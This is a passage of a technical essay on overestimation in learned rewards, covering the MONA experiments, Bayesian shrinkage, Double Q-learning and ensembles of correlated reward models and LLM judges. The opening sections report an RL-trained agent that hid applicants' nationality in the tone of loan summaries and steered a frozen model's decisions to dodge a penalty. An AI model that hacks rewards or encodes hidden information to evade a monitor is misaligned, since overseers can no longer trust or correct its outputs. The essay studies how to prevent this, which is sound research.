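In the loan experiment, the model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application using only that summary. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predict it only 70 percent of the time. Another model penalizes summaries that mention nationality.

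With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to its decisions.

We can learn little from this experiment about how accurate the forecasts must be. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned more reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries instead of mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think the penalty had little effect because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

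They then replaced the approval reward with a simulated continuation. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the agent received the reward for that decision. The hacking returned even though the agent still optimized only one step. The agent learned to write summaries that didn't explicitly mention nationality but whose tone led the frozen model to use it.

Forecasts of the measured reward can therefore become more accurate without becoming better forecasts of true value. The simulated continuation captured a summary's effect on the decision, an effect the original grader ignored. But the reward for that decision favored using nationality, so the simulation passed this flaw on to the approval reward.

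### Learned overseers

All the Camera Dropbox forecasts came from an exact calculation, with or without added noise. In March 2026, Heath extended the experiment to overseers that learn from examples. The software offers exact, noisy and deliberately misspecified approval, and two learned versions. The learned overseers use one simple classifier to predict the probability that an action leads to intended behavior and another to predict the probability that it leads to hacking. The agent's reward is the difference between these probabilities. In one version, Heath calibrated them.

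The best reported run with a learned overseer used the calibrated version and a one-step horizon:

| Training | Hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a calibrated learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the DeepMind team released, from training runs of about a million steps. The run with the learned overseer lasted only 1,536 steps, and none of Heath's runs exceeded 3,072. Most settings also had only one run. The low rate of intended behavior may therefore reflect too little training, a poor overseer or both.

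The absence of hacking is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the longer sequence of blocking the camera and pushing in two. Heath acknowledges that the learned overseers may have been too weak to teach the agent any coherent behavior, and that longer training could improve performance or bring the hacking back. The paper gives no separate results for noisy and misspecified approval, so readers can't tell which kind of forecast error does more harm.

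### What the experiments left unmeasured

Neither the original MONA experiments nor Heath's measured whether the forecasts for the chosen actions were too high. Their reported results cover how often the agents hacked or behaved as intended, and how much reward they earned. An agent can behave as intended while its forecasts are badly inflated, as the DQN agent did in Pong, and it can fail for reasons other than the optimizer's curse.

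Camera Dropbox would be a good place to measure the overestimate, because the experimenters know the exact value of every situation and the noise they added to it. If an agent can move to four equally good squares and the forecasts have independent errors with an SD of 0.9, the formula for equally good actions gives an average overestimate of about 0.93 for the chosen move, almost as much as the reward for pushing in a box. Recording the forecast and the exact value for each chosen move would test this prediction, and comparing the chosen moves with the best available ones would show how much value the agent loses because of the errors.

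## Shrinking forecasts toward a prior

When Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse, they also proposed correcting for it by treating a value forecast as evidence about an action's value instead of as the value itself. The overseer starts with a prior for the true values and a description of how accurate the forecasts are, such as the SD of the errors. The overseer then combines the forecasts with the prior using Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest posterior mean. If the prior and the description of the errors are right, the chosen action is worth its posterior mean on average, so the expected disappointment is zero. The calculation is easy, and most of the difficulty is in getting the prior and the description of the errors.

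### When shrinkage changes the choice

With normal distributions, the posterior mean of action $i$ is

$$g_i=m_i+h_i^2\,(f_i-m_i)$$

where $m_i$ is the prior mean for that kind of action and $h_i^2$ is the reliability of its forecast. Each forecast therefore shrinks toward the prior mean for its own kind of action.

If every action has the same prior mean and the same reliability, shrinkage changes how much the overseer promises but not which action ranks first. Unequal reliabilities can change the ranking, as they did when the payment tests overtook the new scheduler, and so can unequal prior means. Suppose company records show that adding tests saves half a day more than an average step, and rewriting working code saves half a day less. The engineer forecasts 1.0 for a set of tests and 1.6 for a rewrite, in days above an average step, with a reliability of 0.5 for both. The posterior means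 are 0.75 for the tests and 0.55 for the rewrite. With these numbers, a rewrite ranks first only if its forecast is more than one day higher than that of the tests.

Equal shrinkage does even less when the forecasts serve as training rewards. Because GRPO divides by the SD of the group's rewards, halving every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. In methods that weigh the raw rewards against a KL penalty, halving the rewards has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling the penalty's strength. Shrinkage matters more when developers add forecasts to a reward they can measure exactly, as MONA allows. Suppose one step has an immediate reward of 1 and a forecast of 0, while another has no immediate reward and a forecast of 1.5 from a frozen reward model with a reliability of 0.5. The second step has the higher raw total, but shrinkage reduces its forecast to 0.75, so the first step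 then scores higher.

### Measuring reliability with a second rating

Developers can estimate the reliability of an engineer's forecasts by having a second engineer rate the same steps without seeing the original ratings. Suppose the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent:

$$f_1=v+\varepsilon_1,\qquad f_2=v+\varepsilon_2$$

The ratings have only the true value in common, so their covariance is $s^2$. Each has the variance $s^2+e^2$, so their correlation is

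$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}=h^2$$

If two engineers' ratings correlate at 0.5, the reliability is 0.5, and a step that one engineer rates 2 days above average is probably worth only 1 day more than average. The other engineer's ratings show this directly, because their mean for such steps will be only 1 day above average.

With 100 steps, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.075, so the best guess for that step could plausibly range from 0.7 to 1.3 days.

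If the second engineer is less accurate than the first, the correlation understates the first engineer's reliability. For example, reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 produce a correlation of 0.4. By contrast, the slope of the line that best predicts the second rating from the first equals the first engineer's reliability, however noisy the second engineer's ratings are. The slope also stays the same if the developers get second ratings only for steps the first engineer rated highly, whereas the correlation would fall because those steps differ less from one another.

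### Errors that both ratings share

Both calculations count everything the two ratings have in common as real value. Suppose both engineers believe that most patients will book through the hospital's app, when most will actually phone. They will both overrate work on the app and underrate work on the screens the telephone staff use. Their ratings then correlate at

$$\frac{s^2+e_{\text{bias}}^2}{s^2+e_{\text{bias}}^2+e_{\text{fresh}}^2}$$

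where $e_{\text{bias}}$ is the SD of the biases they share and $e_{\text{fresh}}$ that of their individual errors. If the true values have a variance of 1, the shared biases 1 and the individual errors 2, the correlation is again 0.5. But real differences in value make up only a quarter of the variance, so a rating of 2 is worth half a day, and the developers who halve it to 1 still expect twice too much.

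The top forecast among ten steps averages 3.08 days. Halving it removes the 1.54 days that come from individual errors. Half of the remaining 1.54 days is real, and the other half is shared bias.

A frozen reward model is the extreme case because it gives the same response the same score every time. Its repeated scores therefore correlate perfectly, however wrong they are.

To detect a shared bias, the developers need a second measurement that doesn't depend on the engineers' beliefs, such as the eventual outcome. In this example, a regression of outcomes on forecasts would have a slope of 0.25, even if each outcome were a noisy measurement of true value. With 200 finished steps and an SD of 3 days in the outcome errors, the slope has a standard error of about 0.11, which is just small enough to distinguish 0.25 from 0.5.

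If the developers calculate the slope before training and keep it fixed, the agent can't influence it, so MONA still protects against multi-step hacks. But a slope calculated from steps that people proposed may be wrong for the steps the agent learns to propose.

### Estimating the prior from the forecasts

The overseer also needs to know the mean and variance of the true values. The best source is the outcomes of similar past steps. Without them, the overseer can use empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the forecasts. Since the variance of the forecasts is $s^2+e^2$, subtracting the error variance $e^2$ leaves an estimate of $s^2$, the variance of the true values.

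A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with a puzzle. One box contains about 50 gold coins, with almost no uncertainty. Nine others are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Each label is the true number of coins plus the difference between two random whole numbers from 0 to 20. Another reader asked how to calculate the right correction for the box labeled 60.

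The random differences have a variance of 73.3, and the nine printed numbers have a variance of 71.5. They vary no more than they would from noise alone, so the estimate of $s^2$ is zero. The best guess for all nine boxes is therefore their average, 48.6, and the box with 50 coins is the better choice. In fact, the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine. (Nine numbers are too few for a precise estimate, and another draw could have suggested a moderate reliability.)

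Mudd and colleagues use a version of this method for A/B tests at Meta. They estimate the spread of true effects from past experiments and set the prior mean to zero because most product changes have small effects.

A single prior for every action ignores differences between kinds of action. A hierarchical model gives each kind its own average and treats those averages as draws from a wider distribution. The fewer forecasts a kind has, the more its estimate is pulled from its own average toward the overall average. *The optimizer's curse* recounts that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did Gelman's 2007 paper.

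Pooling is especially important in training, because the agent receives many ratings of the same kind of step. Suppose the average values of different kinds of step have an SD of 1 day, and the values of steps of the same kind have an SD of half a day. The engineer's forecasts for new schedulers have an error SD of 2 days, and 100 of them have averaged 1 day above an average step. A single forecast has a reliability of only 0.24, so if the developers shrink each one separately, schedulers earn an average reward of 0.24. But the average of the 100 forecasts has a reliability of 0.96, so schedulers are probably worth about 0.96 days more than an average step.

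Suppose a familiar kind of step is really worth half a day more than average, and its forecasts have an error SD of half a day. Their reliability is then 0.83, and the step earns an average reward of 0.42 after separate shrinkage. The agent would learn to prefer this familiar kind to schedulers, even though schedulers probably help nearly twice as much. A hierarchical model prevents this by shrinking each scheduler forecast toward 0.96 instead of zero. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post made the general point that separate Bayesian estimates don't solve the problem if they leave out information that the options share.

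### When the prior is wrong

Suppose a new kind of step is really worth an average of $m$, but the overseer's prior puts its average at $m_0$. Even if the engineer's forecasts are unbiased, the shrunk forecasts are wrong by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,(m_0-m)$$

If a new kind of step saves a day more than the prior assumes, shrinkage underrates it by half a day when the reliability is 0.5, and by 0.8 days when it is 0.2. The overseer relies most on the prior for steps that are hard to judge. New kinds of step are often hard to judge, and they have no record to base a prior on.

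Unlike fresh forecast errors, the error from a wrong prior recurs with every rating, so training builds it into the agent's behavior. Suppose the starting policy proposes the new kind of step 10 percent of the time, steps vary equally within every kind, and the KL penalty has $\beta=0.25$ days. A reward that correctly put the new kind a day ahead on average would raise its share to 86 percent. If the wrong prior reduces that lead to half a day, the share rises only to 45 percent. The agent then also produces fewer examples that could show the developers that the prior was wrong.

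The average forecast for the new kind is a day above the prior mean, which is a warning that one of them is wrong. If true values and errors both have an SD of one day, that gap is about five standard errors with fifty forecasts. The new kind might really be better than the prior implies, or the prior might be right and the engineer might be overrating the new kind. The forecasts alone can't distinguish these explanations. In the earlier example, the engineer overrated complete rewrites by five days, so a hierarchical model would learn too high an average for rewrites and shrink future forecasts toward that inflated average.

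The prior can also have the wrong spread. If the overseer assumes that true values have an SD of half a day when it is really one day, and the error SD is one day, every forecast shrinks to a fifth of its size instead of half. The top step of ten is then valued at 0.44 days but is worth 1.09. The proposals still rank correctly against each other, but one would need a forecast of 7.5 days instead of 3.0 to beat the backlog of bug fixes, so the agent would almost never leave it. A poor prior may also explain why Hu and Tang's Bayesian acceptance rule did badly on math problems.

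Mudd and colleagues simulated several such mistakes for a company that selects experiments with significantly positive results. With the right prior, ordinary shrinkage removed the selection bias completely. When the true effects were on average higher than the prior assumed, shrinkage became less accurate as the gap grew. When most effects were small but a few were very large, shrinkage with a normal prior could do worse than no correction, because it shrank the estimates of the very large effects too much. It also shrank estimates too much when the company had selected experiments on two related measures, such as clicks and revenue, but the analysis used only one. A good result on clicks is some evidence that revenue rose, and the correction ignored that evidence.

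Their solution, Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage, gives each experiment its own prior variance, which grows with the size of the measured effect. If $\tau$ is the usual prior variance and the prior mean is zero, an experiment with a measured effect of $\hat\theta$ gets the variance

$$\frac{\hat\theta^2+\tau}{4}$$

With $\tau=1$ and an error variance of 1, a measured effect of 2 shrinks to 1.1, almost as far as under ordinary shrinkage. But a measured effect of 10 shrinks only to 9.6, where ordinary shrinkage would give 5.

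They tested the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples. The mean absolute error against the repeated results was 1.28 thousandths for the uncorrected estimates, 1.12 with ordinary shrinkage and 1.01 with hybrid shrinkage. Because the repeated results are also noisy, these figures probably understate how much closer shrinkage brought the estimates to the true effects.

Hybrid shrinkage may be less suitable for value forecasts than for A/B tests. An A/B test averages over many people or groups, so a huge measured effect is more likely to be real than to be a huge sampling error. But an extremely high forecast from an engineer or a reward model may be an extreme mistake. Under the same settings, hybrid shrinkage would reduce a forecast of 5 for a worthless rewrite only to 4.3, while ordinary shrinkage would reduce it to 2.5.

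### The debate over the Bayesian remedy

Muehlhauser brought the remedy to a wider audience in 2011. He asked whether Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was right to doubt an analysis that gave work on existential risks from AI an astronomical expected value. He answered that some skepticism was justified, and that Bayes' theorem with an appropriate prior was a fairly straightforward way to apply it. Several commenters immediately asked where an appropriate prior would come from.

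Chris Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, developed that objection in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a 2019 essay on the website Coverage Critic. Smith argues that the Bayesian remedy is often a "wrong-way reduction", a term the writer David Chapman coined for replacing a hard problem with a simple solution that requires something people don't usually have. The remedy requires a record of past estimates and precise measurements of what the options estimated achieved, which philanthropists rarely have. For example, the case for some deworming charities depends on follow-ups to a single study, in which children had much heavier infections than most children do today.

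Chris Smith also rejects two common substitutes for data. One is to treat all possibilities as equally likely, which turns ignorance into a specific and possibly wrong claim. The other is to rely on an intuitive prior, as Karnofsky recommended. Smith's own intuitive estimate of the chance that people will emulate whole brains on computers within a lifetime went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 before settling at 1 in 1,000. Any estimate that depends on such a number could change by a factor of a hundred depending on the mood of the person making it. The essay recommends favoring options that look good under several different models, surveying experts, and funding work that produces visible results soon enough to learn from.

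In the forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), one defender of the Bayesian approach argued that using several models doesn't escape the curse. Someone who picks the option that looks good under the most models will tend to pick one whose count of favorable models is too high. The commenter also asked what advice in the essay would apply to a group that chooses the most promising projects but not to one that chooses projects at random. Learning more and using several models would help both groups, while the Bayesian correction deals specifically with selection. This is a good reply to the essay's alternatives, but it doesn't supply the missing prior that the correction needs.

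A more technical objection in the same discussion is that Smith and Winkler's proof averages over the decision-maker's own prior, and the theorem holds for any prior, even one that doesn't match the real world. The commenter illustrated the problem with coins. Suppose someone choosing among nine coins wants the one most likely to land heads. Eight are actually fair, but the chooser considers every long-run frequency of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely for each of the eight. The chooser knows that the ninth lands heads 70 percent of the time.

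The chooser flips each coin twice. After two heads, a fair coin has a posterior mean of 3/4, so it beats the ninth coin. The chance that at least one of the eight fair coins lands heads twice is

$$1-\left(\tfrac34\right)^8\approx0.90$$

The chooser therefore picks the best coin only 10 percent of the time, slightly less often than it would at random. The chosen coin's posterior mean averages about 0.75, but the coin lands heads only 52 percent of the time.

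A defender answered that the prior was the mistake, since anyone who thought the coins were probably fair would assign them frequencies near one half. The first commenter agreed but said that real priors will almost always be somewhat wrong, and that each additional option is another chance for a lucky result that the prior doesn't fully correct. Both are right. The theorem's guarantee depends on correct inputs, so someone who has made them up can't rely on it.

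Empirical Bayes can correct some bad priors. The uniform prior implies that two flips of the same coin will give one head and one tail a third of the time, while fair coins do so half the time. With 100 fair coins, each flipped twice, the chooser would expect about 33 mixed results and see about 50, which is strong evidence against the prior, but eight coins would provide little evidence.

A theorem that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961 also supports shrinking forecasts. It applies to three or more measurements with independent, normally distributed errors of the same known size. Shrinking them all toward a fixed point, by an amount calculated from the measurements, lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. Shrinkage can still make the estimate for one unusual option worse, because the theorem covers only the total error. It also doesn't improve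 the choice between options, because it shrinks all the estimates equally.

Ben-Haim also asks where the distributions come from, and his lecture notes offer a method that needs no prior. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value $q$ and calculates how large an error each action could tolerate before its value might fall below that minimum:

$$\frac{f_i-q}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the typical size of the error for action $i$, and the decision-maker picks the action with the highest result. In the earlier example, the tests have a forecast of 1.5 and an error SD of 0.5, and the scheduler has a forecast of 3.0 and an error SD of 2. With a minimum of half a day, the result is 2.0 for the tests and 1.25 for the scheduler, so the decision-maker picks the tests. Raising the minimum to 1.2 days changes the results to 0.6 and 0.9, and the decision-maker picks the scheduler. The method therefore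 replaces the prior with another judgment, the minimum, and the choice can depend on it just as heavily.

Chris Smith accepts that the Bayesian remedy may be excellent for organizations with plenty of data on both their estimates and the results. An overseer who trains an agent has more data than a philanthropist facing an unprecedented cause. The hospital's engineer rates hundreds of steps, and a colleague can rate many of them again, so the developers can estimate the size of individual errors and the spread of the forecasts fairly well. They have far fewer outcomes for detecting biases that engineers share, and none for a kind of step that nobody has tried.

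## Ensembles and independent second forecasts

Shrinkage corrects forecasts with a prior, which may be wrong. Developers with several forecasters can instead use one to choose an action and another to estimate its value, which makes the estimate more accurate. Or they can combine all the forecasts before choosing, which can also lead to a better choice. The benefit of either method depends on how much the forecasters' errors differ.

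### One engineer chooses, another values the choice

In the ten-step example, true values and errors both have an SD of one day. Suppose the agent takes the step that engineer A rates highest, and engineer B then rates the same step without seeing A's forecast. On average, A's forecast for that step is 2.18 days above the value of an average step, while B's forecast and the step's true value are both 1.09 days above it.

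B's forecast isn't inflated because B's errors had no influence on the choice. Let $k$ be the step that A ranks first. B's forecasts are unbiased for every step, and if the two engineers' errors are independent, A's choice of $k$ reveals nothing about B's error on it. With the true values held fixed,

$$\mathbb{E}[f^B_k]=\mathbb{E}[v_k]\le v_{\text{best}}$$

Hado van Hasselt introduced this "double estimator" in *Double Q-learning* (2010). Cross-fitting in A/B tests applies the same idea to two halves of one dataset.

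The inequality also shows that B's forecast tends to underestimate the best step's value, because A sometimes picks a worse step and B's forecast is unbiased for the step A picked. In the example, the best step is worth 1.54 days on average. As an estimate of that value, B's forecast is on average 0.45 days too low, and A's top forecast is 0.64 days too high. If all ten steps were equally good, A couldn't pick a wrong one, and B's forecast would be right on average for both the chosen step and the best step.

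The underestimate can be larger than the overestimate it replaces. Suppose there are only two steps, one worth 1.5 days more than the other, and the error SD is still one day. The higher of A's forecasts is on average 0.10 days above the value of the better step, but B's forecast for A's choice is on average 0.22 days below it. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that such cases exist for every variant of cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses on one part of the data and evaluates on another. In an example from that paper, researchers estimated the error rate of a classifier whose true error rate was 50 percent. They got 41.7 percent when they reported the result for its best-scoring settings, and 54.2 percent when they used nested cross-validation.

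No method avoids both biases in general. The value of the best option has a kink where one option overtakes another. Any reasonable estimate changes smoothly with the data, so it can't be right on average at the kink and on both sides of it.

An overseer who only wants to know what the chosen step will deliver can ignore this, because B's forecast is unbiased for that step, with an error SD of one day. If the developers know the prior, they can reduce the error by adding A's and B's forecasts, both measured from the average step, and dividing by three. This estimate also averages 1.09 days for the chosen step, and its error SD is only 0.58 days.

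B's forecast avoids the selection effect only while nothing selects on it. If the developers use it as the agent's reward, training will favor the kinds of steps that B overrates. If a frozen reward model took B's place, the policy could even learn to exploit errors on individual steps. A separate forecast is therefore more useful for auditing the agent's choices than for rewarding them.

The engineers' errors also have to be independent. If A's and B's errors for the same step have correlation $\rho$, B's forecast for A's top choice is too high by $\rho$ times A's overestimate. At $\rho=0.5$, B's forecast is 0.54 days too high.

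### Double Q-learning

In Q-learning, the highest estimate for the next situation enters the target for the current step, so overestimates spread backward. Double Q-learning interrupts this by keeping two sets of estimates, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$. After the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, receives the reward $r$ and reaches situation $s'$, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one of the two sets at random to update, say $Q^A$.
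2. It finds the action $a^*$ that has the highest value in $s'$ according to $Q^A$.
3. It looks up the value of $a^*$ in $Q^B$ and moves $Q^A(s,a)$ toward $r+\gamma\,Q^B(s',a^*)$.

When the algorithm picks $Q^B$ instead, the two sets swap roles. Each experience updates only one set, so their errors differ, but the agent can use the average of both to choose actions.

In the earlier example, Q-learning's target for the database query was 15 days instead of 11, because one next step was rated 14 when all of them were worth 10. Double Q-learning would still select the step rated 14, but would use the other set's estimate of its value. That estimate might be 8 or 12, but the target averages 11 if the other set's errors are independent of the first set's and average zero.

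Van Hasselt tested Double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible bets and the option to walk away. Each dollar bet loses about five cents on average, so the best choice is to leave. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued every bet at more than $22. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner. Roulette suits the method because nearly all the bets are equally bad and picking the wrong one costs almost nothing.

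The underestimate matters when actions differ more, because Q-learning relies on the value of acting as well as possible from the next situation onward. *On The Estimation Bias In Double Q-learning* (Ren, Zhu and Hu, 2021) shows that the underestimate can create several stable solutions that aren't optimal. Training can settle on one of them, where low estimates lead to more low estimates.

Double DQN, which raised scores in Atari games, only partly applies the idea of an independent second forecast, because its two networks share many errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated values in all but one of 57 Atari games, the exception being Montezuma's Revenge. They trained one network to output two sets of estimates, each learned from different samples of the agent's experience. This reduced overestimation in 42 games,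 improved performance in 47, and raised a combined measure of the scores by 31 percent.

More independence reduced the overestimates further but didn't improve play. With two entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the improvement over Double DQN shrank to 23 percent. When the separate networks also learned from separate stores of experience, performance fell substantially. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that sharing layers helps both sets of estimates generalize from limited data. Forecasters who share nothing may each know less, even though their errors are more independent.

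### Averaging forecasts before choosing

If the developers average the forecasts first and then choose, the extra forecasters can improve the choice itself. Suppose $n$ forecasters rate every step, each with an error variance of $e^2$, and any two forecasters' errors for the same step have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, and divides by $n^2$:

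$$\frac{n\,e^2+n(n-1)\,\rho\,e^2}{n^2}=e^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

More forecasters shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. Putting the new error variance into the best-of-K formula gives these results for the ten-step example, in days:

| Forecasters | Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | True value of the chosen step | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
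| 1 | – | 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.21 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.63 |

Averaging forecasts from four independent forecasters removes more than two thirds of the overestimate and helps the agent pick better steps. If the forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four removes less than a third, and adding more cannot bring the overestimate below 0.63 days. The developers can still correct what remains by shrinking the averaged forecast, if they know how reliable it is.

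The correlation in this formula is between different forecasters' errors on the same step. Errors common to every step don't count, because they don't affect the ranking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models that judge several responses to one prompt. Averaging doesn't remove an error the judges share, but selection can exploit that error only if it varies between responses.

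Another way to describe the loss is to ask how many independent forecasters would give an equally accurate average. Setting $e^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ equal to the variance above gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Four forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones, and a panel of any size is worth less than $1/\rho=2$.

### Mean, minimum and variance-penalized mean

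An average doesn't reflect how much the forecasters disagree. Suppose four engineers rate the payment tests at 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6 days above an average step, and the new scheduler at 0.5, 0.9, 3.0 and 4.0. The scheduler has the higher mean, 2.1 against 1.5, but an overseer who counts only the lowest forecast for each step would choose the tests, whose minimum is 1.4 against the scheduler's 0.5.

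A third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$\text{mean}-\lambda\times\text{variance of the forecasts}$$

The developers choose $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the tests keep a score of 1.5, while the scheduler drops to 1.05.

If all steps are equally hard to judge and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the mean is the best of the three. With ten steps and four forecasts for each, choosing the step with the highest mean forecast would yield about 1.38 days. Choosing the step whose lowest forecast is highest would yield about 1.26 days, because the minimum discards most of the information in the forecasts. The minimum would also understate the chosen step's value by about 0.4 days.

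Taking the minimum becomes useful when some steps are harder to judge than others. If forecast errors have an SD of half a day for familiar steps and two days for unfamiliar ones, the lowest of four independent forecasts is on average 0.5 days below the true value for familiar steps and 2.1 days below it for unfamiliar ones. The minimum therefore lowers the scores of unfamiliar steps more, without anyone having to label them.

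Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. For forecasts $f_1,\dots,f_n$ of the same action, the pessimistic reward is

$$-\beta\,\ln\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n e^{-f_j/\beta}\right)$$

For very large $\beta$ this is the mean, and for $\beta$ close to zero it is the minimum. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, it is the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to the strength of the KL penalty, so that developers don't have to tune $\lambda$ separately.

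There is another reason to use that value. Training against a frozen reward model favors unfamiliar steps as much as if the overseer had overrated each one by $e^2/2\beta$, and a penalty of the same size cancels this advantage. In the earlier example, this penalty would bring the share of unfamiliar steps back down from 45 percent to 10 percent.

That works only if the disagreement between forecasters matches the error variance of their average, which it rarely does. With four independent forecasters, the disagreement is on average four times as large as that variance, so the penalty is too strong. With a correlation of 0.9, it is only about a ninth as large, so the penalty is too weak. Estimates of disagreement from a small ensemble are also unreliable. Hahami and colleagues calculate a relative error of about 71 percent for five members. With a weak KL penalty, the penalized score can fall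 below the lowest forecast. At $\beta=0.25$, for example, the scheduler would score −2.1, although no engineer rated it below 0.5.

### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared the three rules in the setup of the 2022 OpenAI study, where a "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their proxies had 44 million. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same comparisons, but in a different order and with different random starting values in the final layer. In half the experiments, they reversed 25 percent of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters.

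The first experiments used best-of-N with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. When no comparisons were reversed, all three rules raised the final gold score by around 30 percent over the average single proxy. When some were reversed, the improvement reached about 75 percent. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the penalized mean, but it eventually declined under the plain mean when some comparisons were reversed.

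In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's minimum or penalized mean reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of strength 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy comparisons, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20 percent when it trained on the penalized mean. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was producing responses that some of the proxies overrated. Ensembles of four or five members gave most of the benefit.

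The gold model produced all the comparisons in these experiments, so apart from the random reversals they contained no bias for the proxies to learn. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human judgments instead and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the responses that optimization produced, especially when the reward models came from different language models.

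They could therefore compare ensembles whose members shared an original model with ensembles whose members didn't. On one task, summarizing Reddit posts, they used the largest reward models in this comparison to pick the best of many summaries. A still larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the starting policy's summary 85.3 percent of the time when they picked with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble that shared an original model, and 90 percent with an ensemble that had different ones. Combining the members' scores by mean, median or penalized mean gave similar results, with the mean usually at or near the top. Taking the minimum was worse overall.

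No ensemble stopped the policy from exploiting errors that all its members made. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with 8 percent in the human-rated data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that a policy can produce responses so unlike the training data that all the reward models make the same mistake when they extrapolate.

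A more recent comparison also found that combining judges affected the forecast more than the choice. Afrin and Shihab had five judge models score up to 32 answers to each math problem and tested every combination of judges. Compared with single judges, the mean of all five reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer by 0.107 on their scale, but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points (interval, 0.3 to 5.8). Neither the minimum nor the penalized mean chose correct answers measurably more often than the plain mean, and both overstated the chosen answer by more. The test covered only 120 problems, and the model that wrote the answers got just 3 percent of them right, so the test could have missed small differences in how well the rules choose.

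Another way to make members differ is to give each its own data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split a set of human preferences into separate parts and train one policy on each. When generating a response, they use the lowest probability any policy gives it, after putting the policies on a common scale. They report consistent improvements over training one policy on all the data, for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Splitting the data makes chance errors independent, but a bias shared by all the human judgments will still appear in every part.

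### How often language models make the same mistakes

Developers who want many forecasts cheaply will probably get them from several language models. Even when these models come from different companies, their errors overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected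 number would have been less than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

More accurate models can make more similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. Ten judges, from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

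These studies measure correlations between right-or-wrong verdicts, and errors in value forecasts might be more or less correlated. If three forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.56, averaging their forecasts in the ten-step example would reduce the overestimate only from 1.09 days to 0.83. With three independent forecasters, it would fall to 0.44.

Different prompts for the same model add little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product data, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. A different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for making decisions tended to make the same errors.

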